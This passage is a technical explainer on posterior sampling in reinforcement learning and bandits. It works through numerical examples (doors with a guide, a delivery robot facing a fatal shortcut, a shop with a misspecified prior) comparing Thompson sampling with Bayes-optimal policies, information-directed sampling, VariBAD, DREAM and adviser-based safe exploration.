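A Thompson agent shows the new product whenever its sampled success rate exceeds 0.55, which happens 45 percent of the time whether one customer is left or a thousand. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) calls Thompson sampling myopic and reports that it tended to explore too much in experiments.

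The calculation for the two customers treats the shop's belief as something that changes with each observation. A Bayes-adaptive MDP extends this to any unknown MDP. Each of its states is a pair (s, b), where s is the state of the environment and b is the agent's posterior over MDPs. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r̄(s, a) + Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b′)

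Here r̄ and P̄ are the expected reward and the transition probabilities averaged over b, and b′ is the belief after the agent sees the transition to s′. If the rewards are unknown too, the sum also runs over the possible rewards. The agent doesn't know the true MDP, but it knows the Bayes-adaptive MDP exactly, because the prior and Bayes' rule determine all its probabilities.

The optimal policy for this larger MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy. No other policy has a higher expected reward under the same prior, because any agent has to base its actions on its history, and the pair (s, b) keeps everything in the history that matters for the future. Information has value in this calculation only if it leads to better actions in the time that remains.

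The Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute because there are so many possible beliefs. In a problem with six states and two actions, where any state might follow any other, each step has 12 possible combinations of action and next state. A single 20-step episode then has 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, possible histories. Some histories lead to the same belief, but there are still far too many beliefs to list. Wang and colleagues note that there is no efficient way to compute the Bayes-optimal policy in general, or even to approximate it with a guarantee.

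The bandit with independent arms and discounted rewards is a well-known exception. Russo and colleagues explain that the Gittins index gives the exact Bayes-optimal policy there, although the agent has to solve a separate stopping problem for every arm in every period. The result fails in more complicated problems. PSRL avoids this computation by planning in an ordinary MDP with six states.

### Ten doors and a guide

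Suppose an agent faces ten doors. One door gives a reward of 1 every time the agent opens it, and the others always give 0. Each door is equally likely to be the good one. Instead of opening a door, the agent can use a turn to ask a guide, who points to the good door. Asking gives a reward of −0.5.

A posterior-sampling agent samples one of the ten doors and acts as if it were certainly the good one. In that sampled world, opening the door earns 1 and asking the guide loses 0.5. The same is true whichever door it samples, so the agent never asks. It would not ask if asking lost nothing, or even if it earned 0.9, because the agent acts as if it already knows the good door, and opening that door earns 1.

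The agent therefore tries the doors one by one. The good door is equally likely to be first, second or tenth in this search, so the average number of failures is

(0 + 1 + … + 9)/10 = 4.5

and each failure costs 1 in regret. An agent that asks the guide loses the 1 it could have earned in that turn plus the fee, for a regret of 1.5, and then makes no mistakes. With a hundred doors, searching would have an average regret of 49.5, while asking would still have a regret of 1.5.

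The best choice depends on how many turns the agent has:

| Turns | Expected reward from trying doors | Expected reward from asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 995.5 | 998.5 |

The Bayes-optimal agent asks immediately if it has at least two turns and tries a door if it has only one.

Optimism doesn't lead the agent to ask the guide, because the agent already knows that asking earns −0.5, while any untried door might earn 1. Acting on one sample for a whole episode doesn't help either. The shop agent discovered the lens because some of its sampled models gave the lens a high value, but here no sampled model gives the guide a high value.

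*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example of this kind, in which one action gives a small reward whose size identifies the best action. It also gives a more practical example, in which a shop recommends several products at once to a customer of unknown type. Suppose there are 20 types and five places on the page, and the customer always chooses a matching product when shown one. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would fill all five places with matching products. A Thompson agent therefore samples one type and fills the page with products for that type. It needs 10.5 pages on average to find the right type, while an agent that shows products for five new types on each page needs 2.5 pages on average. The mixed page also has the highest expected immediate reward, so even a greedy agent would do better than Thompson sampling.

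### Weighing regret against information

Russo and Van Roy proposed information-directed sampling (IDS), which puts a number on what each action would reveal. Let Δ be the expected regret of an action in the current turn. Let g be its expected information gain, meaning how much the observation should reduce the agent's uncertainty about which action is best. Uncertainty here is entropy, which for ten equally likely doors is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The agent minimizes the information ratio

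Δ² / g

It can also randomize between actions, in which case Δ and g are averages. Russo and Van Roy proved that it never needs to randomize between more than two.

In the door example, asking the guide has a regret of 1.5 and removes all 3.32 bits of uncertainty, so its ratio is 1.5²/3.32 = 0.68. Opening a door has a lower expected regret of 0.9, but it gives 0.47 bits of information because the agent already expects to find nothing, so its ratio is 0.9²/0.47 = 1.73. No mixture of the two has a lower ratio than asking, so the IDS agent asks the guide straight away.

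Information-directed sampling (IDS) only approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. It minimizes the ratio of squared expected regret to information gain, and this ratio does not depend on how much time is left. The agent can therefore give up reward on its last turn to gain information it will never use.

If Ψ is the average information ratio over T turns, expected regret is at most

√(Ψ · E · T)

where E is the entropy of the best action under the prior. This holds for any method. For any given belief, IDS has a ratio at least as low as that of Thompson sampling, so upper limits on Thompson sampling's ratio also apply to IDS. A lower ratio at every belief does not by itself prove lower total regret, because the two agents collect different data.

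Russo and Van Roy therefore also compared IDS and Thompson sampling in simulations. None of the simulated problems had a revealing action, so they should have suited Thompson sampling. The table gives the average regret for each problem. The first had ten arms and ran for 1,000 pulls, the second had ten arms, and the third had 30 actions that shared five unknown weights. In the last two, IDS used a measure of information based on variance, which is faster to compute.

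| Problem | IDS | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 18.0 | 28.1 |
| Normally distributed rewards | 58.4 | 69.1 |
| Shared weights | 29.2 | 38.0 |

IDS did better on average than Thompson sampling in all three problems, but its bad runs were worse when rewards were normally distributed. There, its regret exceeded 158 in 5% of runs, while Thompson sampling's exceeded 127 in 5% of runs. An optimistic method tuned for each of the last two problems matched or slightly beat IDS on them.

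IDS needed considerably more computation than Thompson sampling. With ten success-or-failure arms, IDS took 11 milliseconds per decision and Thompson sampling took 0.025, a factor of about 440. With 70 arms, the factor was over 6,000. A shop that makes one decision per customer could wait 0.2 seconds for each, but a service that makes thousands of decisions per second might not be able to.

In an MDP, the agent has to compare the information ratios of whole policies, and the time this takes could grow exponentially with the number of states and the length of the episode. Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the ratio with a sum. Before each episode, their agent picks the policy that maximizes

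expected reward + λ · information gained about the environment

where λ sets the weight on information. The information gain splits into a separate bonus for each state and action, so the agent can find the policy by ordinary dynamic programming.

They proved that with a suitable λ, Bayesian regret under any prior that treats the steps of an episode as independent is at most of order

S^(3/2) · A · H^(3/2) · √T

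up to logarithmic factors. This exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of S · √(A · H), which is about 38 for six states, two actions and 20-step episodes. Hao and Lattimore acknowledge that the bound is not the best available. It shows that the method works, not that it beats PSRL. The sum also rewards information about every part of the environment, including parts that make no difference to the best policy. Russo and Van Roy had warned about this in bandits, and their ratio counts only information about the best action.

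### Conditioning the policy on the whole belief

If the agent can train on many similar tasks, it can learn how to explore instead of calculating the value of information each time. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach and illustrates it with a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to find a goal hidden in some cell away from the start. It earns 1 for every step on the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step. After 15 steps it returns to the corner, but the goal stays where it is.

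When an agent must find a goal in an unknown cell of a grid, posterior sampling picks a possible goal cell, takes the shortest route there and, if the cell is empty, picks another. It often crosses cells it has already ruled out. A Bayes-optimal agent instead sweeps through the remaining cells in an efficient order. Posterior sampling does not plan such a sweep because the sweep would not be the best policy for any single goal position.

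Zintgraf and colleagues compared each agent's average reward per episode with that of an agent that knew where the goal was. The Bayes-optimal agent matched the informed agent from the second episode and VariBAD from the third, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. The posterior-sampling agent had an exact posterior, so its delay came from how it used the posterior, not from errors in it.

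PEARL samples one z, a short description of the task, from its posterior and gives that sample to the policy. VariBAD also infers a posterior over z, but it gives the policy the posterior's mean and variance. When several goal positions are still possible, PEARL's policy has to act as if one of them were correct, while VariBAD's policy can learn a search that takes all of them into account.

At every step in a new task, the agent does the following:

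1. A recurrent network reads the latest action, reward and state and updates the mean and variance of z.
2. The policy takes the current state together with this mean and variance and chooses an action.

During training, a third network, the decoder, predicts the rewards and states of the whole trajectory from z, including those that lie in the future. At each step, the encoder and decoder maximize

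the average log-probability of the trajectory given z − KL(new belief ‖ previous belief)

Predicting the future forces the encoder to infer what is in places the agent has not visited. The second term keeps the belief from changing more than the data justify. In the grid, the decoder's predictions showed the agent ruling out one cell after another, and the variance of z fell almost to zero once the agent found the goal.

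Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize total reward, including the reward it earns while exploring, averaged over the training tasks. This average is an expected reward under the prior, so the best policy that training could find is the Bayes-optimal one for that distribution of tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues don't guarantee that training will find this policy, though it nearly did in the grid.

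Even in its first episode, VariBAD performed nearly as well on simulated robots as an agent given the task in advance. RL², which has a recurrent network but no explicit belief, also adapted within one episode, although it did worse than VariBAD when a half-cheetah had to find out whether to run forward or backward. Hoppmann and Scholz take RL²'s fast adaptation as a sign that the recurrent network accounts for much of VariBAD's success.

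They also point out that nobody has shown VariBAD to be Bayes-optimal on harder distributions of tasks. On one set of Meta-World tasks, its success rate varied between 50 and 80 percent from episode to episode. On unfamiliar robot tasks, it did much worse than a transformer-based agent. Zintgraf and colleagues had expected VariBAD to perform poorly outside the training distribution, because the encoder's belief would be wrong and the policy would not respond to it properly.

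DeepMind's Adaptive Agent combines VariBAD's approach with a large transformer. According to Hoppmann and Scholz, it adapts to new tasks in a large simulated 3D world about as quickly as people do, though some of the tasks are too hard for both.

### Learning to explore with a separate objective

A policy like VariBAD's could in principle learn to consult a guide, but it may not learn this in training. Advice helps only an agent that can act on it, and early in training the agent can't. Asking then takes time and brings no benefit, so the agent stops asking and never learns to use the answer.

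*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan et al., 2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Its method, DREAM, trains two policies with separate objectives. DREAM requires an ID number for each training task, which is easy to provide if, for example, every kitchen in a robot factory is labeled.

1. An encoder turns the task's number into a short description z, and a policy learns to solve the task given z. A penalty on the information in z removes details that the policy doesn't need.
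2. A second policy learns to explore. A decoder tries to predict z from what this policy has seen, and the policy's reward at each step is the improvement in that prediction, minus a small cost for taking time.
3. In a new task, the agent explores for one episode, predicts z from the results, and gives it to the first policy.

The first policy can learn without exploration because z already contains the information it needs. The exploration policy then has a clear target, even if the first policy doesn't perform well yet.

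Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on a grid where four coloured buses each go to a different corner. The destinations vary from task to task. The goal is in one of the corners and can move between episodes, so the agent should learn where all four buses go. In one version there are also grey buses that never help. In another, a map shows all the destinations.

DREAM learned to ride the coloured buses, ignore the grey ones, and go straight to the map when there was one. Without the penalty on the information in z, it wasted its exploration on the grey buses. VariBAD and two other methods that train exploration and task performance together learned nothing useful from their exploration and walked to the goal.

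Liu and colleagues calculated the best result posterior sampling could achieve, rather than training an agent. Even with an exact posterior and the optimal policy for every bus layout, it was clearly below DREAM's result. An agent that is certain of the layout rides the one bus that goes to its current goal and has no reason to look at a map, so better training of PEARL could not solve the problem.

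The last test was a 3D room that the agent saw through 80-by-60-pixel images. The agent had to walk around a barrier to read a sign that gave the colour of the correct object. The reward was 1 for collecting the correct object and −1 for collecting the wrong one. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The other methods learned to avoid all the objects and earned rewards close to 0.

Liu and colleagues designed these tasks so that exploring requires different behavior from solving the task, and they ran each method only three times. Reward in the exploration episode also did not count, so DREAM learns to explore without considering the reward it gives up. The Bayes-optimal policy has to weigh exploration against lost reward because every episode counts toward its total, as it would in a hospital or a shop.

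### When the difference matters

These examples do not contradict the regret bounds. Goo and Hong's theorem still shows that PSRL's regret grows at the best possible rate under any prior, and *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) proves bounds of the best possible order for several classes of bandits. A growth rate describes regret on the hardest problems of a given size over a long time. In the door example, posterior sampling loses 3 more than the agent that asks the guide, but only once. That loss is 0.3 percent of the reward over 1,000 turns, but more than a third over ten turns.

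A short horizon can also make posterior sampling explore too much. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who has time for fewer plays than there are slot machines. The gambler would do better to settle for a good machine among the first few, but one who uses posterior sampling keeps trying new machines in search of the best.

The other condition is that the information is concentrated in actions that could not be the best, such as asking a guide or reading a map. An ordinary bandit has no such actions, because the agent can only learn about an arm by pulling it, and it most needs to learn about the promising arms. In Russo and Van Roy's success-or-failure problem, IDS got about 10 more successes than posterior sampling, out of roughly 900. Posterior sampling is probably good enough for a web shop with many customers and no action like asking a guide, but probably not for a robot that has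 two attempts in a new kitchen.

Among the alternatives to posterior sampling, VariBAD and DREAM need many training tasks that resemble the new one, and DREAM also needs an identifier for each training task. IDS needs no training tasks, but it takes much more computation.

An agent can still use posterior draws to measure information. Russo and Van Roy estimate the information ratio from a set of draws when they can't compute it exactly, and Hao and Lattimore's method also samples from the posterior. PIPS, the algorithm for finding the best policy, uses its draws to decide what to investigate. In the door example, each door would be the good one in about a hundred of a thousand draws. Opening a door would separate about a hundred draws from the rest, while the guide's answer would sort all thousand into ten groups. An agent that compared the draws would see that the guide is worth asking,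 even though asking is not the best action in any single draw.

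## Irreversible mistakes, wrong priors and changing environments

PSRL's regret bounds assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. They also assume that the true environment was drawn from the agent's prior and stays the same while the agent learns. Many real tasks break at least one of these assumptions.

### A shortcut that may be fatal

Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip a day. The usual route earns 1 per trip. The robot could also take a shortcut, and it considers two possible worlds. In one, the shortcut is safe and earns 2. In the other, the shortcut ends in a shaft that the robot can never leave, so it earns 0 on that trip and every day afterwards. The robot gives the safe world a probability of 0.1.

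A posterior-sampling robot draws a world before each trip and takes the shortcut whenever it draws the safe one. The usual route is the same in both worlds, so it teaches the robot nothing about the shortcut, and the posterior stays at 0.1 until the first try. The probability that the robot takes the shortcut at least once in its first n trips is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^n

which is 65 percent for 10 trips and 99.5 percent for 50. A smaller probability for the safe world only delays the attempt. At 0.01, the chance is 63 percent after 100 trips.

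Over 1,000 trips, the usual route earns 1,000. The posterior-sampling robot makes nine ordinary trips on average before it tries the shortcut. There is then a 10 percent chance that the shortcut is safe and the robot earns 2 on each of the remaining 991 trips, so its expected total is about 207. The Bayes-optimal robot would take the shortcut only if the safe world had a probability above one half.

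PSRL's bound for episodic tasks does not apply to a robot trapped in a shaft, because the robot never returns to the start. The bounds for tasks without episodes hold only if there are no such traps, and Agrawal and Jia's bound becomes infinite if the robot cannot get out.

A good prior protects the Bayes-optimal robot here, but no algorithm can do well in every environment that has traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An algorithm that first chooses a with probability p falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more, so in that world the algorithm loses about half or more of the possible reward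 on average. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which trying an unknown action and avoiding it can both be disastrous.

### What still holds in general environments

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies what Thompson sampling can guarantee under very weak assumptions. The agent starts with a countable list of environments that includes the true one, and gives each a positive prior probability. The environments need not be MDPs, so the next observation can depend on the whole history, and the agent may see only part of the state.

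The agent draws an environment, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps. The agent reduces ε towards zero over time.

Leike and colleagues proved that, in every environment on the list,

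E[V*(h) − V(h)] → 0 as the number of steps grows

where h is the history so far, V*(h) is the best achievable discounted reward from that point on, and V(h) is what the agent can expect to get. This is convergence in mean. It allows the agent to make bad mistakes infinitely often, provided that their probability shrinks to zero.

They also showed that Thompson sampling does not achieve the stronger guarantee that the gap closes with probability one. In a simplified version of their example, an agent can earn ½ per step by staying put or spend two steps testing a door that might lead to more. The door stays locked forever in one environment and unlocks at a different time in each of the others. An agent that finds the door locked at step 1,000 can rule out all earlier unlocking times but no later ones. It therefore keeps testing the door, more and more rarely, and loses a little reward each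 time.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved the stronger guarantee with an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. They also say that Thompson sampling achieves a third kind of convergence, in which the average gap over the agent's lifetime shrinks to zero, but Leike and colleagues had left open whether it does.

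All of these guarantees compare the agent's reward with the best it could achieve from its current position. At the bottom of the shaft every policy earns 0, so the robot counts as optimal whatever it does. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an agent with such a guarantee has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain hidden treasure.

Regret does count the fall, since it compares the robot with one that never took the shortcut. To prove that regret grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. Their definition compares an agent that has acted optimally up to step t with one that has acted as badly as possible. Both act optimally from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values shrinks to zero as t increases.

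This condition is hard to meet if the discount factor is constant. With a factor of 0.9, an agent that needs ten steps without reward to recover loses 65 percent of its discounted value, whether it is at step 100 or step 1,000,000. The agent's effective horizon therefore has to grow over time, but more slowly than the number of steps taken. Under these conditions the average regret per step goes to zero, but the theorem gives no rate.

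Cohen and colleagues later proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that if an agent is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, then any given event eventually either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being unable to bring its destruction about. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot keep earning close to the maximum reward forever. They count Thompson sampling among the agents it covers, based on the third kind of convergence.

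### Asking an adviser

Kosoy modified PSRL so that the agent can hand a decision to an adviser. The agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the adviser would behave in it. It then works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, draw a hypothesis from the posterior.
2. At each step, find the best action under that hypothesis.
3. Take the action if, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser might take it too. Otherwise, let the adviser act.
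4. Update the posterior with the result and with any choice the adviser made.
5. Discard hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

Suppose the robot's adviser takes the shortcut half the time if it is safe and never if it is fatal. When the robot draws the safe world, its plan is to take the shortcut. Because the adviser would never do so in the fatal world, the robot lets the adviser choose. If the adviser takes the shortcut, it must be safe. If the adviser takes the usual route, the probability of the safe world falls from 10 to 5.3 percent. After four such choices it is 0.7 percent, which is below the robot's threshold of 1 percent, so the robot gives up on the shortcut without having risked the shaft.

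Kosoy assumes only that the adviser never makes an irreversible mistake and that in every state it has at least some fixed chance of taking an optimal action. If the agent's planning horizon is 10,000 times longer, the bound on its loss per step is ten times smaller, but it hands about ten times as many decisions to the adviser.

The other assumptions are stricter. The true environment must be among the hypotheses, and the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions must be finite. The regret bound grows roughly with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so a hundred hypotheses multiply it by about a thousand. The agent can also discard the true hypothesis after an unlucky run of data, which leaves a small risk of a fatal mistake.

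Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that without further assumptions, any algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues assumed that what a mentor does in one state is a good guide to similar states. Under this assumption, their agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. The agent can handle infinitely many states but does not use posterior sampling.

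However, learning can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a state, the regret bound after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten numbers, reducing the bound on average regret per step tenfold takes 10²² times as many steps.

An alternative is to impose a safety constraint. In a constrained MDP, as Belomestny and colleagues define it, the agent maximizes its reward subject to

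J(π) ≥ d

where J(π) is a second value of the policy π, such as the number of days the robot can expect to stay in service, and d is the minimum allowed. This does not protect an agent that applies the constraint only to its sampled model. When the robot draws the safe world, the shortcut satisfies the constraint in that world. The robot would have to check the constraint in every plausible world, much as Kosoy's agent checks whether an action is safe. According to Plaut and colleagues, existing work on constrained MDPs instead gives the agent knowledge in advance. Some of it assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, and some assumes a known safe policy and regular resets.

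### When the prior is wrong

Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the online shop's prior allows only two values, 0.1 and 0.2, for the probability that a customer takes the camera, but the true value is 0.5. A cart with a camera is worth 8, so suggesting the camera seems to be worth at most 1.6, less than the notebook's 2. The shop therefore never suggests the camera, which would actually be worth 4 on average, and loses an average of 2 per customer.

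A continuous prior gives zero probability to each individual MDP, but this is usually harmless because the prior still gives positive probability to the set of MDPs very close to the true one.

Now suppose the shop's two hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.5, and it gives the true value, 0.5, a prior probability of 0.001. It suggests the camera only when it draws 0.5, so the first camera suggestion comes after 999 notebooks on average. If the customer takes the camera, the expected number of notebooks before the next suggestion falls to about 400. If the customer declines, it rises to about 1,600. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 999. Most runs speed up as evidence accumulates, but a few unlucky ones become so slow that the average does not improve.

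Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, used this property to analyze bandits with two arms and two hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a small prior probability p, the worst-case regret after T pulls is of order

√(T/p)

Reducing p by a factor of 100 therefore makes the worst case ten times worse. They proved that the upper and lower bounds match in this setting and conjectured that a similar upper bound holds with more arms and hypotheses.

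For a fixed p, the average loss per pull still shrinks to zero. But if p is as small as 1/T, the bound is proportional to T. The probability that the shop suggests the camera to none of its T customers is then (1 − 1/T)^T, or about 37 percent for large T. The shop therefore loses at least 0.74 per customer on average.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, explain that this is different from ordinary statistics, where more data usually correct a bad prior. A Thompson agent collects almost no data on actions that its prior has dismissed. For bandits with A independent arms and rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that a wrong prior adds at most

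√(A · D/2)

to the regret bound per pull, where D is the KL divergence from the true prior to the agent's prior for each arm. With two arms and D = 0.02, that is 0.14 per pull. The penalty does not shrink with time, and they give an example in which the loss really does persist. The same tendency to dismiss actions is useful when the prior is right, because the agent doesn't waste time on hopeless options.

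Small errors matter less over short periods. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling with the wrong and the right prior over H steps. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in total expected reward is at most

2 · H² · ε

where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. Roughly, the two agents choose differently at each step with probability at most 2ε, and one different choice can affect the reward of all H steps. With ε = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.8 over 20 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 2,000, which is useless because the agent cannot earn more than 1,000. In the worst case, no bound can improve on this growth with H². The result also extends to tasks with states.

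Goo and Hong's theorem does not remove this problem, because it averages regret over the agent's own prior. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* shows that if the true prior differs, the regret bound is multiplied by at most the largest factor by which the agent underestimates any environment's probability. DPT has the same kind of protection when its test tasks differ from its training tasks.

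Osband and colleagues reported a more encouraging simulation in 2013. Over 100,000 steps of RiverSwim without resets, PSRL learned quickly despite a misspecified prior. They did not explain how the prior was wrong, but the prior they describe for their experiments is vague and optimistic. It gives each of the six possible next states a count of 1/6, so after ten identical transitions the other five states share less than 8 percent of the probability. The expected reward for an untried action is 1, the highest possible. An agent with such a prior tries everything and soon corrects its mistakes. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how PSRL would perform with a prior that gives the best action almost no chance of being best.

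### When the environment changes

A narrow posterior becomes a wrong prior if the environment changes. Suppose the shop has suggested the camera to 100 customers and ten took it. With a uniform prior, the shop's posterior is Beta(11, 91). Suggesting the camera is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of customers take it, and the agent samples a rate that high about once in 8,800 customers. If tastes then change so that half of all customers would take the camera, the shop will probably not notice for a very long time.

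One remedy is to discount old data. After every customer, the agent multiplies all its counts by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99, and leaves the prior unchanged. It has to include the counts for actions it did not take, or its beliefs about them would never widen. After about 230 customers without a camera suggestion, the camera's counts shrink from 10 and 90 to 1 and 9. The posterior is then Beta(2, 10), and the agent suggests the camera in about 20 percent of draws. In an MDP, the agent can similarly discount the counts in every row of transition probabilities.

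The disadvantage is that the agent never stops exploring. With a discount factor of 0.99, its data never carry more weight than 100 recent customers. Even if tastes have not changed, the agent keeps making unnecessary camera suggestions, each of which loses 1.2 on average, so regret grows linearly. PSRL's regret bounds don't apply, because the discounted counts no longer give the posterior for a fixed environment.

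Periodic resets are easier to analyze. The agent discards all its data every M steps and starts again from the prior. If the environment stays fixed between two resets and the agent can recover from its mistakes, its regret in that period is at most about c · √M, where c depends on the size of the problem. If the environment changes during the period, the agent can lose up to M, assuming rewards between 0 and 1. With L changes in T steps, total regret is therefore at most about

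c · T/√M + L · M

Frequent resets increase the first term and rare ones increase the second. The best M is proportional to (T/L)^(2/3), which gives regret of order L^(1/3) · T^(2/3). To choose M, the agent needs a rough idea of how often the environment changes. After each reset, it also has to relearn everything that stayed the same.

Both remedies are dangerous in environments with traps. A robot that has learned from its adviser that the shortcut is fatal would forget this, either gradually or at the next reset, and start considering the shortcut again.

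The agent can instead use hypotheses that allow the environment to change, as in the example of the door that may unlock later. Cai and colleagues point out that a standard regret bound for Thompson sampling in bandits holds even if rewards change over time, provided the agent's model describes the changes correctly. With ten arms and 1,000 pulls, the bound is about 0.11 per pull.

However, that bound compares the agent only with the best single arm over the whole period. Suppose the camera is worth 4 for the first half of the year and 0 for the second, while the notebook is always worth 2. Showing either product all year earns an average of 2 per customer, but switching from the camera to the notebook at mid-year would earn an average of 3.

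Even a correct model of the changes can lead to too much exploration, because new uncertainty keeps appearing and some of it is not worth resolving. In the earlier example, a shop chooses between an old product that 55 percent of customers buy and an untested new one. If the new product's success rate is instead redrawn for every customer, uniformly at random between 0 and 100 percent, what the shop learns from one customer doesn't help with the next. A Thompson agent still shows the new product 45 percent of the time, although only half of customers buy it on average.
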